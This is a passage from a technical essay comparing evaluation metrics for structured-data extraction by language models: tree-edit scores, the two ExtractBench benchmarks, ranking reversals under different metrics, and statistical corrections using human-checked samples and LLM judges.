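The small value of λ is also debatable. If d covers only the matched pairs, as its name suggests, an output that omits one of ten invoice lines scores 0.99, while one that includes the line but gets it completely wrong scores 0.90. A model could raise its score by omitting lines it is likely to get wrong. *TaxoBench* (2026), which compares hierarchies of research topics by a very similar method, applies the full penalty of 1 for every missing node.

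### The test on 2,400 variants

Wang and colleagues tested STED on altered copies of 75 JSON records. They made 2,250 copies by changing between 10% and 100% of a record in one of three ways: renaming fields, paraphrasing values, or changing what the values meant. Another 150 copies were nested differently. The comparison included BERTScore, a plain tree edit distance that ignores content, and DeepDiff, a program that lists the differences between two data structures. These are the average similarities to the original records.

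| Change | STED | BERTScore | DeepDiff | Plain tree edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values paraphrased | 0.981 | 0.960 | 0.805 | 1.000 |
| Values changed in meaning | 0.954 | 0.958 | 0.799 | 1.000 |
| All field names replaced by equivalents | 0.856 | 0.988 | 0.913 | 0.759 |
| Nested fields flattened | 0.051 | 0.897 | 0.809 | 0.000 |
| Flat fields nested | 0.000 | 0.989 | 0.781 | 0.506 |

A good metric should give low scores to records whose values have changed in meaning, but STED and BERTScore do not differ significantly on these records. STED's average scores for changed and paraphrased records are 0.027 apart, compared with 0.001 for BERTScore. But 0.027 is less than the standard deviation of STED's scores among the changed records (0.039). Some changed records scored a perfect 1.000 and some paraphrased ones only 0.918, so no cut-off would reliably tell them apart. The averages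 for both groups include lightly altered records, which should score fairly high.

STED also gives a lower score to records with harmlessly renamed fields (0.856) than to records with altered facts (0.954). A low score for renaming would make sense if software looks up fields by name, but the paper describes the renamed records as functionally equivalent. Its statistical appendix is also confusing, because it presents high scores for "semantic equivalents" as a strength of STED and BERTScore when those records are the ones with changed meaning.

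STED's clearest advantage over BERTScore is in detecting changes to a record's nesting, which barely affect BERTScore. The paper is inconsistent about the size of the effect, though, giving STED's score for broken structure as 0.0 in the abstract, 0.23 in the introduction, and 0.000 and 0.051 in the appendix. Outputs that pass a schema check can't have broken nesting, because the schema fixes it.

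One of Wang and colleagues' main arguments against BERTScore is that it penalises records for listing their fields in a different order. They did not test this, because they sorted the fields before running BERTScore. Sorting takes little compute, so a developer who prefers BERTScore could do the same.

The paper calls its assessment "human-aligned" but reports no human ratings. The researchers decided which changes were harmless when they generated them. The results therefore show how STED responds to artificial changes, but not whether it agrees with people about the errors that models actually make.

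Wang and colleagues then compared the consistency of six models, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first. Consistency is different from correctness, since a model that makes the same mistake every time is perfectly consistent. Their formula also uses only the spread of the similarities between answers, so ten answers that all differed from one another by the same amount would get a perfect score.

### How people rate tree-based metrics

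The human evidence is better for tables. In *Beyond String Matching*, Horn and Keuper (2026) asked three people to rate 518 tables that software had extracted from PDF files, from 0 to 10, by how well each preserved the original content. They compared the ratings with TEDS, the standard tree edit metric for tables, which counts a structural mismatch as an error of 1 and uses edit distance inside cells. TEDS had a correlation of 0.68 with the ratings, compared with 0.70 for GriTS, which aligns rows and columns as a grid, and about 0.93 for the best LLM judges.

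Horn and Keuper's examples show why TEDS does poorly. One extracted table had flattened headers, leftover formatting marks and "N/A" in place of a dash, all of which lowered its score. It also had 112 where the original had 1.12, and 2.8 where the original had −2.8, but these errors hardly affected the score because each changes only one character. TEDS takes the table's structure into account, but it compares values as strings, so it has the same problems as edit distance.

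The gap between TEDS and the LLM judges is probably smaller for JSON records, because the extraction programs returned tables in several formats and a schema removes most such variation. The raters also saw a list of possible errors that a language model had prepared, which may have pulled their ratings towards the judges'. But judges that hadn't helped prepare the list did almost as well as the one that had.

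For 19 of the 21 extraction programs, Horn and Keuper report both TEDS and the score of an LLM judge. The two rankings are fairly close (rho is about 0.87), but they put different programs first. Mistral OCR 3 has the highest TEDS, 0.88, but ranks fourth by judge score. Gemini 3 Pro ranks first by judge score and has a TEDS of 0.85. MinerU2.5 and Qwen3-VL tie on TEDS at 0.78, although the judge gives them 6.5 and 8.4 out of 10.

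*Fine-Tune an SLM or Prompt an LLM?* (2025) describes a more favourable case. It scores automated business workflows with a tree edit metric, FlowSim, and reports that the scores correlate well with human evaluation. A workflow is mostly structure, made of steps and branches, so the metric measures most of what matters. But FlowSim compares each output with a single reference workflow, although several may meet the same request, and it doesn't detect an "else" step without an "if". The researchers count such broken workflows separately.

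### Two benchmarks named ExtractBench

Another approach is to give each field its own rule, as the accountant did with the Acme records. Two unrelated 2026 benchmarks, both named *ExtractBench*, do this to very different degrees.

Ferguson and colleagues at Contextual AI published their metric in February. The schema names the scoring method for every field. An identifier needs an exact match, an amount may differ by 0.1%, and a language model decides whether two names mean the same thing. The schema can also include instructions, for example that "Inc" and "Incorporated" are equivalent. A language model also pairs the items of an array and lists those that are missing or invented. The scoring distinguishes a field that the model being tested left out from one that it filled in when the document has no value for it.

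Ferguson and colleagues ran six models on the benchmark's 35 documents, which contain 12,867 values. Only 107 of the 210 outputs were valid, and 4.6% of the fields passed. Seven financial filings, whose schema has 369 fields, account for 84% of the fields, and no model produced a valid output for any of them. Without the filings, the pass rate was 28.0%, and among valid outputs it was 72.9%. The providers' schema-enforcement features reduced the share of valid outputs from 51% to 37%, partly because every provider's software rejected the schema for résumés.

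The models' ranking depends on whether invalid outputs count. GPT-5 comes first on valid outputs, with 80.4% of fields correct, but fourth overall, with 4.0%. Most of its valid outputs were for credit agreements, the easiest documents in the set, so its first place is weak evidence of its accuracy on the others. Both Claude models scored zero on the same credit agreements because Anthropic's software didn't accept PDFs of more than 100 pages. Rules for scoring individual fields don't determine how to treat a model that returned nothing to score.

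Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026), at the company LlamaIndex, published the other *ExtractBench* in July, with 370 documents from 67 document types. Their scoring program uses no language model. It converts dates to one format, removes surplus spaces, and then requires an exact match for almost everything else, including numbers. It uses the Hungarian algorithm to pair records, counting mismatched values as in the invoice example. Some fields on scanned forms have looser rules, such as phone numbers, which need to match only in their last ten digits. A reference can also list several acceptable readings of the same field.

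Of the 14 systems tested, LlamaIndex's own product, LlamaExtract Agentic Plus, came first with an F1 of 95.6%, followed by OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 at 93.6%. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 87.9% on documents of up to 10 pages but 27.9% on those of more than 50. On long documents, recall fell much more than precision, so systems mostly dropped records rather than misreading them.

LlamaIndex has a stake in the result. The references for real documents also came partly from extraction systems. When all the systems in a pool agreed on a value, it went into the reference without human review, so any error they all made would remain.

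| | Ferguson and colleagues | Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Names and free text | Language model or fuzzy match, as the schema says | Exact match after light normalisation, with a few exceptions |
| Amounts | Within 0.1% | Exact |
| Lists of records | Paired by a language model | Paired by the Hungarian algorithm |
| Field left out | Separate from an explicit null | Same as an explicit null |
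| Acme output A | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Acme output B | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The last two rows assume that the first benchmark's schema treats vendor and country as names, and that the second's reference lists no alternative readings. Under those assumptions, two benchmarks with the same name and purpose rank the Acme outputs in opposite orders. The strict score for A is fairer than it looks, because Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues write each field's description so that only one answer is expected, for example by specifying its format. A model told to copy the vendor as printed should not expand "Ltd".

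They also give full credit for a correct null, which is reasonable because forms often leave fields empty and a model should not invent values for them. But on a form with 100 fields, 60 of them blank, an output of all nulls would score 60%.

### What happens to the disagreements

These designs remove several causes of disagreement. They ignore the order of an object's fields, and the order of a list if the schema defines it as unordered. Shared field names and brackets cannot raise the score if the program compares only values. A missing invoice line doesn't cause all the lines after it to be marked wrong. These faults all come from treating a record as text, and a program can correct them without judging meaning.

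Somebody must decide, however, which variants are harmless. Ferguson and colleagues' tolerance of 0.1% is sensible for a rounded figure in a small invoice, but on a $500 million loan it would accept an error of $500,000. Their other cut-offs, 0.7 for the language model's judgment and 0.8 for fuzzy matching, could also have been set differently.

The formula for partial credit can also make the score depend on units. By default, *Object Aligner* scores two numbers g and p as 1/(1 + |g − p|). Reading the Acme total as 1520 instead of 1250 then scores 0.004, which is appropriately low. If the invoice gave its amounts in thousands, the same error would be 1.52 for 1.25 and would score 0.79. Drchal warns that the overall score is useful for ordering outputs but is not a fraction of correctness. Developers who know about this problem can choose exact comparison for amounts.

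Changing the weights in a metric can reverse a ranking even when the outputs stay the same. *LitXBench* bases half of its overall score on measurements, which its researchers consider the most important category, 20% on processing conditions, and 15% each on materials and their microstructure. Suppose one model scores 0.80 on measurements and 0.68 on each of the other three categories, while another scores 0.68 on measurements and 0.76 on each of the others. The first model leads by 0.74 to 0.72 with those weights, but the second leads by 0.74 to 0.71 with equal weights. Neither set of weights is wrong, but a developer who mostly needs the processing conditions should not rely on the ranking produced by the published weights.

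Few papers test how much such choices matter. *Evaluating and improving AI agents for sequencing protocol understanding* (2026) recomputed its benchmark's scores with different similarity weights and different thresholds for pairing items. In its held-out evaluation, changing the thresholds moved the average F1 by up to 0.031. That change is small when comparing a weak system with a strong one, but large enough to reorder models whose scores differ by a point or two.

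Declared rules still have an advantage over a single similarity score, because readers can see and dispute them. If a schema allows an error of 0.1% in the total, anyone who disagrees can change that limit and rescore the same outputs.

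## How should model quality be judged when the metrics disagree?

Every published score depends on the metric, the reference answers and the rules for parsing the output as well as on the model, and changing the metric, answers or rules can reorder the models. Output A, for example, has a value accuracy of 1/3 under one set of normalisation rules and 1 under another. The text-to-SQL system CHESS rose from seventh place to joint first when auditors corrected the questions and reference queries.

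Developers want to know what share of a model's values a person would accept if they had the source document and knew what the values were for. That share is the model's true accuracy. It does not depend on those choices, and each metric is a biased estimate of it. If a model leads under metrics with different biases, that is fairly good evidence that its true accuracy is higher. Agreement between exact match and token F1 is weaker evidence, because both deduct about as much for a harmless variant as for a wrong value. If the lead depends on the metric, the developer has to decide which errors matter in the application, and usually has to get people to check some outputs.

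### Averaging the metrics

Some benchmarks average the metrics instead of choosing between them. Singh and colleagues sort their main leaderboard by an Overall score, the plain average of seven metrics over text, images and meeting transcripts. Three of these metrics depend on the values, and the other four on the form of the output.

| | GPT-5.4 | GLM-4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Value accuracy | 0.798 | 0.804 |
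| Token F1 | 0.869 | 0.868 |
| Whole-record match | 0.469 | 0.508 |
| Schema validity | 0.993 | 0.965 |
| Share of the reference's paths present | 0.988 | 0.959 |
| F1 over paths | 0.981 | 0.957 |
| Share of values with the right type | 0.993 | 0.965 |
| Average of all seven | 0.870 | 0.861 |
| Average of the three value metrics | 0.712 | 0.727 |

GPT-5.4 has the highest average across the seven metrics, at 0.870 compared with 0.861 for GLM-4.7. On the average of the three value metrics, it falls to fourth place with 0.712, behind GLM-4.7 (0.727), Qwen3.5-35B and Gemini-2.5-Flash.

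GPT-5.4 leads by 0.027 on the average of the four form metrics and trails by 0.015 on the average of the three value metrics. If the value metrics get a share w of the total weight, GPT-5.4 wins when 0.027(1 − w) > 0.015w, which holds for w below about 0.65. Weighting all seven metrics equally gives w = 3/7, or about 0.43, so GPT-5.4 wins.

Weighting the metrics equally is therefore no more neutral than any other weighting, and it counts validity more than once. Scores for validity and for correct types are identical to three decimals for all 21 models, and an invalid output also gets zero on the value metrics. Counting validity repeatedly is reasonable if an invalid output means a lost record, but on valid outputs alone, GLM-4.7 has higher value accuracy than GPT-5.4 (about 0.83 versus 0.80).

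The average also needs a rule for missing results. Phi-4 could not process the meeting transcripts because of its context limit. Singh and colleagues multiplied its average of 0.850 by the share of records it had completed, which lowered it to 0.831 and put the model in 18th place. Without this adjustment, Phi-4 would have ranked ninth, though skipping the hardest records probably raised its average a little.

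Other formulas hide the weights better. *Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?* (2026), which covers papers on growing crops together, combines the agreement of the values (S), an F1 score for whether a value is present at all (F) and the coverage of the reference (C):

$$E = \frac{2SFC}{SF + C}$$

A model that finds every field has F = C = 1. If its values agree with the reference only half as well as they should (S = 0.5), it still scores 0.67. That score may suit a researcher who will check every value by hand and mainly wants nothing left out, but it would be far too high for a model that makes payments automatically.

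### Re-scoring the same outputs

*When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (Lu, Zhu and Li, November 2026) measured how often choices like these reorder systems. It uses the term *evaluation contract* for the scoring function, the version of the reference answers, the threshold policy, the output format and the prompt language. Changing any of the first three leaves the predictions unchanged, so any resulting difference in scores comes from the scoring alone.

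The main test was document-level relation extraction, the task of listing facts that link two entities (such as a person and an employer) in a whole document. Researchers in this field often report the gap between a method's F1 on facts stated in one sentence and its F1 on facts spread over several, and present a narrower gap as progress. On 498 documents with the original references, the gap for a method modelled on ATLOP was 0.031 wider than the gap for another method, P3M, with a 95% interval of 0.017 to 0.046. With revised references and the same predictions, it was 0.005 narrower, but the interval for the difference (−0.019 to 0.009) includes zero, so the second result is a tie.

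The revised references added 10,887 facts that the original annotators had missed, 71% of which spanned several sentences. Some methods benefited more than others from the revision.

Lu and colleagues ran 57 such comparisons on 21 pairs of systems and found 13 reversals. Ten came from the threshold policy, three from the version of the references and none from the scoring function. The ten threshold cases all repeat one contrast. A relation extraction system gives each candidate fact a score and reports those above a threshold, and many systems learn their own threshold. Forcing the ATLOP family to use a fixed threshold of 0.5 lowers its F1 by 47 to 61 points. Language models that return JSON seldom have such a threshold, so the threshold finding has little bearing on them.

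The choice of metric can still matter despite the zero for the scoring function. Relation extraction systems pick labels from a fixed list, so they have little room to vary their wording. When the team re-scored 16 German-to-English translation systems, switching from BLEU to BERTScore reversed the ranking of 10 of 120 pairs. On 11 later translation test sets, 14.1% of pairs changed order between chrF and BERTScore. Among three question-answering models, one pair changed order between exact match and token F1.

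A simple inequality explains where reversals can happen. If switching metrics moves the scores of models X and Y by Δ_X and Δ_Y, the order cannot change as long as

$$|S_X - S_Y| > |\Delta_X| + |\Delta_Y|$$

On Singh and colleagues' text records, GLM-4.7 leads GPT-OSS-20B by 0.137 on value accuracy. Switching to token F1 changes the two scores by 0.054 and 0.059. The lead is larger than those changes combined, so the order can't reverse. GLM-4.7 leads GPT-5.4 by only 0.005, and that order reverses under token F1. A developer who has computed both metrics can see whether the order changes, so comparing the lead with the combined changes is mainly useful as a warning about close leads.

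When re-scoring the same predictions reverses a ranking, the new ranking also applies to those predictions and not necessarily to the methods that produced them. Lu and colleagues retested three published claims, using their own retrained versions of the systems. The claim that DREEAM beats ATLOP failed under the revised references. When they retrained both methods on revised training data, DREEAM led again, by 0.48 F1 points.

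### Declaring a tie

One response to disagreement is to stop ranking models that the metrics cannot separate. Lu and colleagues standardise each metric's scores, average them across the metrics chosen in advance, and redraw the test items at random many times to see how much the difference between two models' scores varies. If the 95% interval for the difference includes zero, they declare a tie.

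On two sets of translation systems scored with BLEU, chrF and BERTScore, this rule declared a tie for all 14 pairs whose ranking reversed between metrics. It called 56 of the 120 German-to-English pairs ties, but in 37 of those (66%) at least one metric on its own showed a clear difference. For Chinese to English, the same was true of 22 of 25 ties (88%). These ties may be correct, since the metric that showed a difference may have been wrong, but they leave developers with fewer decisions.

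The rule did worse elsewhere. It caught 73% of 180 reversals on translation test sets not used to design it, and 3 of 13 on relation extraction. It seems to work when few pairs are fragile (9% or fewer in the successful cases) and to fail when many are (57% in relation extraction). Averaging metrics did not clearly bring the ranking closer to human scores. On the German set, the average had a Kendall's tau of 0.700 with human scores, against 0.683 for the best single metric. On the Chinese set, the average had 0.752 and the best single metric 0.771.

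A tie is still useful if it leads the developer to compare the models on other criteria, such as price or speed. But averaging cannot remove a bias that all the metrics share. For a pair like Fir and Oak, where every common metric favours the model that copies the document's wording, the rule could rank the worse model clearly ahead.

### Correcting a score with a human-checked sample

People can measure that bias by checking a sample. Any value that a model returns either passes the metric or fails it, and in both cases it may be right or wrong. So

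$$\text{true accuracy} = P(\text{pass})\,P(\text{right}\mid\text{pass}) + P(\text{fail})\,P(\text{right}\mid\text{fail})$$

The program computes the pass rate on the whole test set. For the other two quantities, people with the source documents check a random sample of the passes and a random sample of the failures. Here are two invented models under exact match:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
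| Values that pass | 60% | 64% |
| Passes that are right | 98% | 95% |
| Failures that are right | 25% | 10% |
| Passing and right | 0.60 × 0.98 = 0.588 | 0.64 × 0.95 = 0.608 |
| Failing but right | 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.100 | 0.36 × 0.10 = 0.036 |
| True accuracy | 0.688 | 0.644 |

Model B leads model A by 4 points on exact match but trails it by 4.4 points after the correction. A's failures are often harmless variants of the reference answer, while most of B's are wrong values. Some outputs that pass exact match are also wrong, for example where a model repeated an annotator's mistake.

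The two human-checked shares are estimates, and their uncertainty carries over. If p is the pass rate on n values, r₁ the share of m₁ checked passes that are right, and r₀ the share of m₀ checked failures that are right, the variance of the corrected score is approximately

$$\frac{p^2 r_1(1-r_1)}{m_1} + \frac{(1-p)^2 r_0(1-r_0)}{m_0} + \frac{(r_1-r_0)^2 p(1-p)}{n}$$

Suppose the test has 5,000 values and people check 100 passes and 100 failures for each model. The standard errors are then about 0.020 for A and 0.019 for B, and the 95% interval for A's lead runs from −0.009 to 0.097. Because the interval includes zero, these 400 checks don't establish that A is better. Doubling the checks narrows the interval to between 0.005 and 0.083, which just excludes zero. Random human checks alone, 200 per model, would give a margin of error of ±9 points instead of ±5, and people would have to check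 about three times as many values to match the corrected estimate.

Developers can get more from the same effort when they compare two models on the same documents. If both models return the same value for a field, both are right or both are wrong, so only the fields on which they differ can separate them. Suppose A and B give identical values for 4,000 of the 5,000 fields. People check 200 of the remaining 1,000 fields, judging both models' values, which is again 400 checks. A's overall lead of 0.044 comes entirely from these fields, where it must be 0.22. Even in the least favourable case, the margin on the overall lead is under 3 points, so the interval is about 0.017 to 0.071. (If the values come from a few long records, errors cluster and the true interval is wider, so it is better to resample whole documents.)

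### Recent methods that combine the two

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) reach the same calculation in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* by looking for the estimate with the smallest possible variance in large samples. Their estimator replaces each automatic verdict with the share of outputs with that verdict that people judged right, then averages these shares. They show that a tuned version of prediction-powered inference, a popular method for combining a few human labels with many automatic ones, is equally precise for yes-or-no verdicts.

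One test of the correction used people's votes between pairs of chatbots, keeping only 10% of the votes (40 to 50 per pair) and using LLM judges for the rest. In several cases, the 90% intervals from the judge alone never contained the true result. The corrected intervals contained it about as often as they should, but they were 0.27 to 0.30 wide. Fifty human checks can therefore give an accurate margin of error, but they will rarely show which of two good models is better.

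An older correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator of 1978, starts from the error rates of the judge. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it, with sensitivity q₁ (the share of right answers that the judge passes) and specificity q₀ (the share of wrong answers that it fails):

$$\text{true accuracy} = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

In the paper's example, a judge passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. A model's pass rate is then 0.3 plus 0.6 times its true accuracy, so two models whose true accuracies are 10 points apart have pass rates only 6 points apart.

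This method could save work by letting a developer measure the judge's error rates once and reuse them for every new model. But it can't change the order of two models, because with fixed error rates the corrected score always rises with the pass rate. In the example above, exact match has a sensitivity of 0.944 and a specificity of 0.910 on model B's values. Applying those rates to model A gives it 0.597 instead of 0.688 and leaves it behind B. A metric can put models in the wrong order when its error rates differ between them, and reusing one set of rates assumes that they don't.

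Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same thing in real data. On biology exam questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but Mistral Large, as judge, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The correction with shared error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Prediction-powered inference with separate samples for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but overstated its lead at 14.9 points. Mistral Large was a poor judge on this task. Fiedler measures a judge's quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Mistral Large scored 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's.

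A shared correction can mislead even when the two figures are similar. On mathematics questions, the models were almost equally accurate and the judge's quality did not differ clearly between them, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) also estimates a judge's error rates from labelled data, but uses them to correct a significance test, with guarantees that hold for small samples.

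Even an inaccurate metric can reduce the number of human scores needed to compare two systems. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) compared translation systems by combining 20 to 200 human scores with 800 automatic ones. If the automatic set is large, the share of human scores a metric saves is roughly the square of the correlation, across items, between the two systems' difference in human score and their difference in metric score. A correlation of 0.6 saves about 36% of the human scores, and 0.2 saves 4%. Even BLEU narrowed the confidence intervals, though much less than MetricX, a metric trained for translation.

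Gao and colleagues also found that scoring both systems on the same inputs was almost always more efficient than using different inputs. They warn that the usual test can find differences that aren't there if the human sample is small. They recommend a permutation test, which randomly swaps the two systems' labels to see how large a difference chance would produce. Their evidence comes only from translation. The method would work the same way for records, but how much each metric would save is unknown.

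### Which metric for which field

A correction is cheaper if the metric starts with few errors, and Ferguson and colleagues argue that no single metric can achieve that across a realistic schema. The evidence in the earlier sections supports roughly these choices:

| Kind of field | Comparison | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier, product code | Exact match | The reference has a typing error |
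| Amount of money | Exact match of decimal numbers, with currency and scale | Thousands pass for units |
| Measurement | Convert units, then allow a stated tolerance | The unit is missing |
| Date | Convert to one format, then exact match | Day and month change places |
| Category, yes or no | Exact match after a fixed list of synonyms | The list is incomplete |
| Name of a company or place | List of accepted variants, then an LLM judge | The judge accepts a similar name |
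| Free text | LLM judge tested against people on that field | The judge favours one model's style |
| List of items | Pair the items, then score each field | Surplus or missing items count too little |
| Query or program | Run it on varied data or tests | The tests are too weak |

The rules for comparing numbers should depend on how the numbers will be used. *Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?* accepts a number within 2% of the reference, which is sensible for crop yields but would allow any total from 1,225 to 1,275 on the Acme invoice. The paper's program is also lenient when either unit is missing, because it then compares only the numbers.

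*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) is stricter about financial documents. It calls for decimal arithmetic at a declared scale, because ordinary computer arithmetic stores numbers like 0.1 only approximately, and it rules out tolerances chosen after looking at the errors. The normalisation rules should have a version number so that readers know which rules produced a score.

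The same paper treats a financial fact as a single combination of company, item, value, unit, period, sign (such as debit or credit) and supporting evidence. A correct revenue figure attached to the wrong year is a wrong fact, but value accuracy would mark only the year wrong, so fields that only make sense together should pass or fail together.

Embedding-based metrics are not in the table because there is no good evidence for using one as the final verdict on correctness for any kind of field here. They may still help choose which failures people should read first, or reduce the number of human checks in the way Gao and colleagues describe.

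### What a report should state

Readers can interpret a ranking only if they know the choices behind it, so a report should name the version of the references, the normalisation and parsing rules, the treatment of invalid outputs and missing fields, and how scores were averaged. It should give schema validity separately from accuracy on valid outputs. If an LLM judge was used, Fiedler recommends reporting whether the scores are corrected, how many human labels the correction used, whether each model had its own labels, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model. If those figures are poor, he advises weakening the claim rather than searching for the estimator that gives the best-looking result.

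A second metric can help readers interpret the main one. *Key Coverage Matters* (2026), on extracting data from scanned clinical reports, uses exact match as its primary metric, along with a version that tolerates small differences at the edges of a value, to separate stray punctuation from real errors. It reports text overlap only as a diagnostic. It also splits recall into the share of values whose field names the system supports and the share of those it gets right. If these shares are 0.9 and 0.8, overall recall is 0.72, and the split helps a developer see whether to add field names or improve extraction.

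Using more metrics gives a researcher more chances to find a flattering one. Suppose two models are equally good, and a researcher compares them on seven independent metrics, each with a 2.5% chance of wrongly showing a clear lead for the model the researcher favours. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.975⁷, or 16%. Real metrics are correlated, so the chance would be lower, but still well above 2.5%.

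Naming the primary metric before seeing the results and reporting the others whatever they show is safer than reporting only one metric, because the researcher may have tried the others and left them out. *Bundesrecht* (2026), which tests the extraction of references to German laws, adds a statistical safeguard called the Holm correction. This compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

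Lu and colleagues fixed their protocol in advance, but they disclose that they then logged 147 amendments and chose both equivalence margins afterwards. Publishing the raw outputs protects readers better than committing to a protocol, because anyone who distrusts a rule can apply another. Re-scoring is also quick. The team re-scored 14 comparisons, each with 10,000 random redraws, in 47 seconds on one ordinary processor.
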